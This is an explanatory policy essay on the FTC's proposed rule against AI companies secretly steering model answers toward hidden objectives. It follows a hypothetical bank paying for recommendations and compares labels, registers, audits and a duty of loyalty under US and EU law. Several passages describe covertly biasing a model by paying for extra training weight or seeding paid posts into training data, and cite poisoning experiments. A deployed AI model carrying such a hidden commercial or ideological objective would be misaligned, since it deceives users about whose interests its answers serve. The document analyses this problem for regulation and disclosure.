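The FTC starts with companies' advertising, quoting slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and xAI's description of its model Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". From these it infers a promise that AI systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". That quotation comes from *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports some parts of the proposal and criticizes others.

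A company breaks this promise if it gives the system a hidden objective. The FTC's example is a model secretly trained to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) quotes the test as whether the company meant "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". Hallucinations, which are false statements caused by the technology's imperfections, don't break the promise, but misleading people about how often they happen could. The FTC also exempts limits that a company sets for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

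The hidden objective also has to be material. The FTC reasons that people rely on a company's promises when they choose an AI service. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency worries that consumers will pay for something that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on answers made worse by a "hidden agenda".

The company can avoid all this by telling users that the system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request", as quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a notice that appears once and then moves to the fine print. The further the objective is from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

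The FTC aims much of the proposal at Colorado. The state's revised AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC fears that companies will avoid liability by making answers less accurate without telling anyone. It argues that Section 5 overrides any state law that requires deception.

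*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replies that obeying a state law isn't deceptive, and that overriding one is a job for Congress. Sayyed points out that a company could follow Colorado's law and disclose that it does. This seems right, since the FTC itself accepts disclosure as a cure.

### Payment as the hidden objective

The proposal lists profit, a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law among the reasons a company might steer its model, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). It treats these motives alike because they "are irrelevant to the application of Section 5". But the examples that lawyers and critics describe all involve ideology, political pressure or state law. When the FTC announced the proposal (FTC, 2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked to hear about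 "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

Suppose Bank A pays a developer to train its model to recommend the bank's savings account, and the developer keeps advertising the assistant as a source of the best answers. The FTC's reasoning applies here because the user wants the best account, the developer has trained the model partly to earn a fee, and most users would want to know that. If the developer has also promised that advertisers don't affect its answers, as OpenAI has, the FTC can rely on that promise instead of inferring one from a slogan.

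However, the words "worse output" could let the developer argue that the payment did not make the answer worse if Bank A's account is as good as any other. The FTC's existing guidance does not have this gap, because a hidden fee can be deceptive even when it leads to the best product. The agency would do better to rely on the rules it used against LendEDU when it pursues a developer that sells recommendations.

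The proposal would add more in cases where nobody pays for a particular answer, as when a developer trains its model not to pick a single best account because undecided users click on more ads. There is no sponsor or paid ranking to disclose, but the model serves a purpose that users may not expect. The developer's best defense would be the FTC's concession that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that this "will often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations". Since users generally know that companies want to make money, the FTC would have to show that they didn't expect the developer to make it this way.

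### When the developer doesn't know

The reasoning fits much less well if Bank A pays bloggers and the developer unknowingly trains on their posts. The model may favor the bank just as much without the user knowing. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's concern as "intentional, design-based steering", and this developer didn't decide to favor anyone. In its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the national security think tank FDD also interprets the proposal as limited to intentional manipulation, and considers that too narrow.

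The rule that motives don't matter won't help the FTC here, because it stops a company from using a good reason to excuse steering answers, and this company hasn't steered any.

The developer could still face FTC action over what it says about its model. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for their claims. If the developer advertises that "no company can pay to influence our recommendations", it probably can't support that claim, because it has no control over most of what people write on the web. It could truthfully make the narrower claim that it accepts no money for recommendations itself.

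The developer might also find out later. Suppose a researcher shows it 500 paid posts in its training corpus and a measurable tilt toward Bank A. If the developer keeps selling the model as impartial, it can no longer claim it didn't know. The FTC would still have to argue that leaving a known bias in place amounts to designing one. That argument would be easier to make if emails showed that the developer kept the bias because Bank A was an advertiser.

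### Accuracy without a baseline

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and EFF, asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The three groups, which campaign for free expression and digital rights, object first that no model has an unaltered state, because a model becomes useful only through fine-tuning, which always involves judgment about which answers are better. They also argue that while a single statement can be accurate or inaccurate, calling a whole language model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

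To illustrate the problem, the law firm ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three assistants chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody could tell from these answers whether a company had steered its model, because there is no correct list to compare them with.

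The FTC can reasonably reply that it doesn't always need to find a neutral model. If a company's records show that it trained a model to give answers the company believed were less accurate, the agency can compare what the company did with what it promised. Sayyed suggests limiting the policy to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would exclude most advice and opinion, where the FTC has no good way to identify the best answer.

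Payment is different because it has its own baseline, the same model without the payment. If the payment buys a line in the system prompt, the operator can compare the model's answers with and without that line, and doesn't have to decide which savings account is best. A regulator enforcing a duty to disclose the payment needs to know only that the operator took the money.

### Who decides what counts as bias

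The three groups also accuse the FTC of judging viewpoints, since it warns about "equity" and "historical injustices" but gives no examples from the other political side. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a prominent notice that they put ideology ahead of accuracy. A later Commission could use the same policy against a model's answers about vaccines or climate change.

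They rely heavily on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said that it is "no job for government" to correct the balance of private expression. The Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as expression. Sayyed notes that whether training a language model is also expression remains open.

ACLU (2026) distinguishes between a model's output and what people use the model to do. Developers' choices about a chatbot's answers can be protected speech, but a company that uses AI to reject job applicants or set credit terms is engaging in conduct, which states can regulate. On this view, Colorado can forbid discrimination in hiring without requiring a model to produce false output.

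Sayyed agrees that the FTC has been selective. A user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal has also been steered away from what they wanted, yet the agency exempts some refusals without explaining why consumers would expect those and not others. Sayyed would instead apply the rule to any undisclosed objective if there is evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them. That version would cover a bank's fee as well as a political goal, and would be much harder to use against one side.

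### The case for the proposal

The FTC is responding to a real problem. Users can't see how a company trained its model, and they accept the answers without checking them over 90% of the time, according to Anthropic research that the agency cites from a Forbes column. The proposal also leaves companies a lot of freedom. A developer can give its model any political outlook as long as it tells customers, and it chooses the advertising claims that the FTC will hold it to. A product that produces speech should not be exempt from the rules against false advertising.

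The comparison with newspapers isn't perfect, either. Readers can compare how two newspapers cover the same story, and they have had years to learn each paper's leanings. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and a slight tilt may be visible only across thousands of answers. If people are less able to discover the bias themselves, the argument for requiring the company to disclose it is stronger. Sayyed also finds that the FTC's standard for a clear disclosure follows the agency's earlier cases.

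Evidence is the proposal's weak point. Sayyed regards slogans like "thinking partner" as puffery, vague boasts that the law assumes nobody takes literally. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI, but not that they expect it to put accuracy first, and the agency cites no survey of their expectations. Its main evidence that developers secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The agency also has little case law to build on. TechFreedom noted in March that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appeared to have led to a decision on the merits.

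Some of the missing evidence does exist for payments. OpenAI's promise of independent answers is too specific to be called puffery, and the FTC has treated hidden payments for rankings as material for years.

### What the government can make a company say

The three groups argue that disclosure doesn't fix the proposal. They say the FTC would make a company announce that it had put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy, a statement of belief that the company may sincerely reject. For example, a developer that trains its model to treat people fairly may think this makes the model more accurate. The FTC also doesn't say what wording would be enough, so a company might change its model to be safe.

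The Supreme Court set the usual standard for compelled commercial disclosures in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require him to disclose those costs. Under this standard, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

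In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that Zauderer didn't cover the notice because it wasn't about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

The disclosure "Bank A paid us $40 for this recommendation" is much like the missing line about court costs. It describes the operator's own deal, the operator's accounts show whether it is true, and people can agree with it whatever they think of Bank A. A disclosure such as "This assistant puts fairness ahead of accuracy" is different because it states a judgment that people will argue about.

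The wording of a payment disclosure still matters. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies report when their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The three groups cite the case to warn against making a company "publicly condemn itself". A required label reading "biased in favor of Bank A" would face a similar objection, and the label would sometimes be false.

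The groups that oppose the FTC's proposal say that some factual disclosures might survive, such as a model's training sources, its results on established tests, and its system prompt. The prompt is a good candidate because the company has already written it, so publishing it requires no new statement of belief. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. If Bank A had paid for a line in the prompt, publishing it would reveal the favoritism, though perhaps not the fee. It would also give the operator a reason to move the instruction from the prompt into the model's training.

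### Where a payment rule is vulnerable

Zauderer was about an advertisement, and a court might decide that an assistant's answer isn't one. The three groups acknowledge that recent cases have raised questions about how far the decision extends, and that courts apply a stricter test when a required disclosure is "inextricably intertwined" with protected speech. A paid recommendation of a savings account looks enough like advertising that Zauderer should probably apply. It is less clear whether it would apply if a banking association paid a developer to make its model more sympathetic to deregulation, because the answer would be political speech, even though the disclosure of the payment would be just as factual.

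The burden of disclosure is another problem. An operator can put a short label beside a paid recommendation with little effort, but investigating the funding of every blog post in a training corpus would take developers far more work. A developer could argue that a law requiring this was unduly burdensome, even if the information would be useful.

The defense is weakest when a disclosure implies that a payment changed the answer. An operator that sells a recommendation knows what the money bought, but a developer that discovers paid posts in its training data may know who paid for them without knowing whether they had any effect. The developer could truthfully say that "Bank A paid for some of the text this model learned from", but if that disclosure appeared beside an answer recommending Bank A, most people would think the bank had bought the recommendation. The developer could then object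 that the government was making it mislead its users.

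## Disclosure regimes compared on the same payment

Suppose Bank A has $1 million to spend on getting AI assistants to recommend its savings account. It keeps $100 a year on each $10,000 deposit, as in the earlier example, so it needs 10,000 extra customers to recover the $1 million within a year. If a million people ask an assistant about savings and half follow its advice, the bank needs to raise its share of the recommendations by two percentage points. If those 10,000 customers would otherwise have chosen Bank B, they lose $50 each, or $500,000 in all.

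The bank could pay a publisher for favorable articles that assistants find when they search and that crawlers copy into training data. It could also pay the developer, either to move the bank's own page up the assistant's search results or to give the bank's text extra weight in training. Suppose the bank's savings guides contain a million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, and the developer trains on them 100 times as often as on other text. The guides' share of the training text rises from 0.00001% to about 0.001%. In the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues, the smallest dose was 0.001%, and it left a shift of 2.3 points after fine-tuning, though in a model far smaller than a commercial assistant.

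Lawmakers could require a label in the answer, or a sponsorship mark that must stay with the text wherever it goes. They could set up a public register of paid data, or ban payment for answers and require audits. They could also impose a duty of loyalty, requiring the developer to put the user's interests ahead of its own and its customers'. The table shows how each option would apply to the $1 million payment.

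| Regime | Paid to a publisher | Paid to the developer for retrieval rank | Paid to the developer for training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the answer | Works only if the developer learns of the payment | Works well | Can tell users that the bank paid, but not whether that changed the answer |
| Mark that stays with the text | Works if the publisher adds the mark and everyone keeps it | Shows who wrote the page, but not that the bank bought its rank | Disappears in training |
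| Public register | Works if publishers must report too | Records the deal, but few users will look | Records the deal and the extra weight |
| Ban with audits | Misses it, because the developer received nothing | Stops it, and auditors can check fairly easily | Stops it, but auditors need the training records |
| Duty of loyalty | Requires reasonable care in choosing sources | Forbids it if users get worse advice | Forbids it if users get worse advice, but the harm is harder to trace |

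### A label in the answer

A label best suits the payment for retrieval rank. The developer took the money and knows which answers used the bank's page, so it can add "Bank A paid us to rank its page higher" at almost no cost. A user who sees the label can ask about accounts at banks that didn't pay. A regulator can check the labels by comparing the developer's financial records with its search records.

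Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned search results that don't clearly disclose advertising or "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking of products". The ban is on a list of practices that are always unfair, so a regulator, unlike the FTC, doesn't have to show that the hidden payment affected anyone's decision. Under the law that added the ban, payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale, but ordinary listing fees and subscriptions don't count. FTC staff drew a similar distinction in 2002, when they treated paid inclusion more lightly than paid placement.

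The directive doesn't mention chatbots, and no EU court appears to have decided whether the ban covers them. The ban probably covers an assistant that searches the web and recommends accounts from what it finds, because the user has typed a query and the directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. An assistant that answers from its weights alone is much less clearly providing "search results", so the ban might not cover the payment for training weight. A developer that hid such a payment could still break the directive's general rule against concealing commercial intent, but the regulator would have to show that hiding it was likely to affect people's decisions.

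Another item on the same list bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the content makes the payment clear. That covers the articles Bank A buys, but a person who asks the assistant may never see a notice at the top of an article.

A developer could try to avoid the ranking rule by selling the bank a $1 million "membership" that includes a better position. Regulators would then have to work out how much of the fee was for ranking. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, didn't settle this because the ban on hidden paid ranking is in a different law.

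### Pachal's objections to labels

In November 2026, Pachal argued that labels would not address the bigger problem. If assistants had to repeat the commercial disclosures on pages they cite, nearly every shopping answer would need a label, since 86% of the answers in GetCited's study cited at least one page with such a disclosure. Labels that common may become meaningless. Users might also think that the bank had paid the AI company rather than a publisher, which would be a problem for OpenAI because it labels its own ads separately.

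Pachal compares using an assistant to hiring a researcher. People don't ask a researcher to label every brochure and hand over the pile, because the researcher's job is to evaluate them. A label might even make people doubt the best available answer.

The first objection is much weaker against a narrower rule. Most of those disclosures were affiliate notices, and at most 1.8% of citations led to pages with advertising labels. If the advertising pages were scattered at random among the 19 checkable sources in an average ChatGPT answer, the share of answers citing at least one would be

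$$1-(1-0.018)^{19}\approx 29\%.$$

Lawmakers could reduce this further by requiring a label only when a paid page supports the recommendation itself. But some affiliate sites do let commissions decide their rankings, and a rule limited to advertising would miss them. Clear wording, such as "Bank A paid the magazine that published this comparison," would avoid suggesting that OpenAI was paid.

Pachal's comparison with a researcher depends on the researcher knowing about the payments. Pachal argues that an AI that can solve famous mathematical problems can probably judge the commercial intent behind a company's FAQ page. That is reasonable, because anyone can see who wrote the page. But if Bank A secretly paid for a magazine article, an AI can't reliably detect the payment, however intelligent it is, because an honest journalist could have written the same words.

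The surveys that Pachal cites also support some form of disclosure. In one, 24% of shoppers who use AI said they did so to avoid sponsored results and ads. They would have good reason to object if AI gave them sponsored articles without a label. In another, two-thirds of readers had felt deceived when they realized that a brand had sponsored an article or video.

### A mark that stays with the text

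A sponsorship mark would be a machine-readable note attached to the article, such as "Bank A paid for this text". Everyone who copied, stored or supplied the article would have to keep the mark. Like payola law's chain of reporting, this regime starts with the people who know about the payment, here the bank and the publisher. The developer would have to preserve the marks it received but wouldn't have to investigate anything.

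An assistant that retrieved the article could then give it less weight or tell the user who paid. Wu and Bao describe a way to track sponsored material while a model writes. The software puts the material between special tags in the text the model reads, so its origin stays explicit. After the model answers, the software can have it check how faithfully the answer represents the tagged text. Wu and Bao designed this for ads the platform inserts, but the tags would work equally well for an article that arrived with a mark.

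In training, the mark would help the developer but not the user. The developer could leave marked articles out of the corpus or draw on them less often, but the finished model's answers would carry no mark. If Bank A has paid the developer to train on its guides, the mark wouldn't help the developer either, because it already knows about the payment.

Publishers could easily add marks or leave them off. Regulators could catch some publishers who omit them by ordering test articles, as *GEOHunter* did in China. Other websites that copied or paraphrased a marked article without the mark would be harder to deal with. Honest publishers might also lose business, because a bank has less reason to buy an article that assistants will discount.

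Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required companies to include signals such as watermarks or metadata in content that certain AI systems generate or alter, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The firm says the AI Omnibus didn't affect that date, but IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists watermarking among the rules that the amendments delayed. The signals show that AI generated or altered the content, but not whether anyone paid for it.

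Wu and Bao also suggest ways for users to remove sponsored material without relying on publishers. One is to have a second, ad-free model rewrite the answer without the promotion, though they doubt this would work if the promotion looks like ordinary advice. Another is to ask the same question from several locations or invented user profiles and keep only what all the answers have in common. This could remove ads that vary from person to person, but not a preference for Bank A created by extra training weight, because every user talks to the same model and the preference would appear in all the answers.

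### The EU's training data summary

A public register would list each payment for data, who paid, how much, and what they paid for. The EU and California already require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to disclose whether anyone paid them.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train those models, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most text, and describe any data from users or other AI models.

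The template is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so developers have to disclose very little about licensed data, where the copyright holder already knows about the deal. They tick a box to say they have licensing agreements and note whether these cover text, images or something else.

If Bank A paid the developer to train on its guides, it would presumably license the guides too. The developer would then tick "yes", just as it would if it had paid the bank. The extra weight given to the guides wouldn't show up either, because the Commission asks which of three ranges the amount of text falls into, not for the exact mix of sources. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

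The bank could make its guides even harder to find by putting them online as a free dataset. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of content, and they can describe the rest in general terms.

The rules don't cover a payment for retrieval rank. Developers don't have to disclose material that a model reads while answering unless the model also learns from it, even though the Commission concedes in a footnote that such material may significantly influence the answers. If the bank paid a publisher, the publisher's website might be on the list of domains, but the list wouldn't show which articles the bank had bought.

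The section on AI-generated data could help a little more. Developers have to name any model on the market whose outputs they trained on directly, including feedback used to shape another model's behavior. If a model that favored Bank A had rated another developer's training examples, a researcher might at least learn which model to examine.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The office won't check whether a developer used particular works, so it is unlikely to come across the bank's guides.

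Developers were slow to publish their summaries. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It graded these documents against 242 criteria and gave one summary, from the image company Bria AI, an A for usefulness. Bria trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose. A developer could get the same grade without revealing that some of its licensors had paid to be included.

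By August, the same research group had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and thought about 20 were still missing. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) grades the summaries mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No developer had identified the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

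### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. The law covers systems released since 2022 and, like the EU rules, doesn't apply to documents an assistant looks up while answering. Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether they were "purchased or licensed by the developer".

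The last item covers money that the developer spends. If Bank A supplied its guides for free and paid $1 million for extra weight, the developer could truthfully write that it hadn't bought them. The bank's name might appear among the sources or owners, which is more than the EU template requires for licensed data. But a developer that described its sources only in broad groups, as OpenAI does, wouldn't name the bank. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose whether a publisher's articles were sponsored.

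AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published the required documentation, as Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* reports.

xAI has published a summary too but is suing to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that they help people compare systems and see where biases might come from.

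In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, so developers still have to comply for now. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief in which the institute supports the law and asks the court to apply a relaxed First Amendment test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

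Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but considers the case worth following for its constitutional arguments. A register of payments to developers might be easier to defend than AB 2013, because knowing that a bank paid to be in the corpus would do very little to help xAI's rivals build a better model.

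On June 30, 2026, the California Senate amended a second bill about training data, *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). The bill deals with copyrighted material, so it wouldn't require developers to disclose Bank A's payment either.

### What a register would need

Both existing laws could become partial registers if they also required the developer to disclose whether anyone gave it money, or anything else of value, to include data or give it more weight. The developer would name the payer, the amount and the weight. That would expose the training payment if the developer answered honestly. To cover the other two payments, the register would also have to include payments for retrieval rank, and publishers would have to report the articles they sell.

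Answering the question would cost a developer much less than documenting its datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2025) considers fully documenting training data one of the main difficulties of complying with AB 2013. A developer may struggle to trace where billions of pages came from, but its accounts already show who sent it $1 million. Reporting by publishers would be much more expensive because there are many publishers and most of the payments are small.

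The person choosing a savings account would probably never look at the register, but rival banks, journalists and researchers would, and they could use it to decide which brands to test. If Bank A appeared in the register in March, a researcher could compare answers from models released before and after its entry. The register would be more useful if it were all in one place. The AI Accountability Lab has suggested that the AI Office host a single portal for the EU summaries because they are so hard to find.

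A dishonest developer could leave out a payment, and an outsider could not easily notice. A more careful developer could arrange the deal so there was nothing to report. For example, the bank might pay $6 million for a software contract worth $5 million, and the developer might then give the bank's guides more weight, supposedly on quality alone. The words "anything else of value" would cover this trade, but somebody would have to prove that the contract and the extra weight were connected.

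### A ban with audits

Less than two weeks after OpenAI announced that it would test ads, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) proposed that regulators prohibit paid influence over chatbots' responses. It also proposed regular independent audits and strict separation between advertising staff and those who train the model to behave well. It argued that labels on ads don't address the main worry, because users can't see whether a company has also adjusted the answers.

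Such a ban would still allow ads beside the answer, so OpenAI could keep its current business. It would stop the developer from selling Bank A a higher retrieval rank or extra training weight. Users wouldn't have to notice or understand anything, a big advantage given how people respond to labels.

An auditor with access to the accounts could start by looking for payments from banks and asking what each one bought, whereas an outsider would have to collect thousands of answers. For retrieval, the auditor could then rerun some searches with the payment's effect removed. For training, the auditor could check how often the developer drew on each source and ask why the bank's guides got 100 times the normal weight. The developer might say that the guides were unusually good, and the auditor would need enough expertise to judge that.

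Auditing the developer would be expensive, and it would have to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. Auditors would also have to interview staff, because a bribe to a contractor for writing favorable training examples wouldn't appear in the company's accounts.

Since the end of 2012, British regulators have imposed a similar ban on commissions for human financial advisers. It covers most of the retail investment products they recommend, so clients pay for the advice themselves. Bans like this can work when there is another source of income. An AI developer has income from subscriptions and labeled ads, but a small company that runs a free budgeting app might depend on commissions and have to close if they were banned.

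The ban's biggest weakness is that it doesn't cover publishers. If Bank A can no longer pay the developer, it can spend the whole $1 million on articles, and the developer can pass every audit while its assistant repeats them. Users might be worse off than if the bank had bought a labeled place in the answer. Lawmakers could extend the ban to publishers, but that would outlaw ordinary sponsored articles, which readers can judge for themselves when the articles are clearly labeled.

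### A duty of loyalty

Pachal thinks the harder question is whom the agent serves. A legal duty of loyalty would settle this by requiring a developer that offers an assistant as an adviser to recommend the best account for the user, whoever has paid. The duty shouldn't apply to a chatbot that openly represents a bank, just as it doesn't apply to the bank's salespeople.

One of Wu and Bao's proposals for AI systems that carry ads comes close to such a duty. They want the answer with advertising to be nearly as useful as the answer without it:

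$$U(\text{answer with ads}) \ge \alpha \cdot U(\text{answer without ads})$$

$U$ measures usefulness, and $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and no higher than 1. In the savings example, Bank A's account earns the user an extra $100 and Bank B's an extra $150. If those amounts measure usefulness, replacing B with A meets the requirement when $\alpha$ is two-thirds or less. Under a strict duty of loyalty, $\alpha$ is 1, so the replacement isn't allowed. Wu and Bao don't choose a value, and a developer that chose its own could pick one low enough to permit almost any sponsor.

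Wu and Bao also propose that sponsored answers represent the sponsor's material accurately and that users be able to keep their personal data out of ad selection. They want a record of each answer's sources, which would help enforce any of the five regimes. But they admit that regulators may struggle to verify compliance, because answers vary between users and sessions.

Loyalty differs from the other regimes because a regulator can test for harm without knowing about any payment. It could ask an assistant several thousand questions about savings and calculate how much users would lose by following the advice. Suppose that, without any payment, the assistant recommends Bank A 30% of the time and Bank B otherwise, and the average loss is $15 per user. If Bank A's money raises its share to 35%, the loss rises to $17.50. The regulator would find $15 of that loss even if nobody had paid, because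 models also recommend some products too often for other reasons. Users lose just as much from a bad recommendation when it is a mistake.

This works for savings accounts with identical terms, where anyone can calculate which is better, but it works badly for therapists or holidays, where a developer can nearly always give a respectable reason for its choice. The developer might also refuse to recommend anything to avoid being sued, and users with no other adviser would lose useful help.

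When the bank has paid a publisher, a loyal developer would have to take reasonable care, for example by checking a magazine's claims about interest rates against the banks' own websites. It would also want to know which articles the bank had paid for, which requires publishers to label them. A duty of loyalty therefore can't fully replace disclosure, though Pachal's headline might suggest that it can, because the developer still needs those labels even if the user doesn't.

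Client consent can weaken a duty of loyalty. American investment advisers owe their clients this duty, but the Securities and Exchange Commission lets them keep many conflicts of interest if clients give informed consent after full disclosure. An AI developer with the same duty might ask for consent in long terms of service that few users read. To prevent this, a law would have to limit what users can waive.

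Courts may also be reluctant to impose the duty without a new law. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided that car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders owed those customers no duty of loyalty. It reasoned that the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One buyer still won compensation under consumer credit law, partly because the commission was so large. An AI developer could argue that it is also just selling a product, but that would be harder to argue if it had advertised its assistant as being on the user's side.
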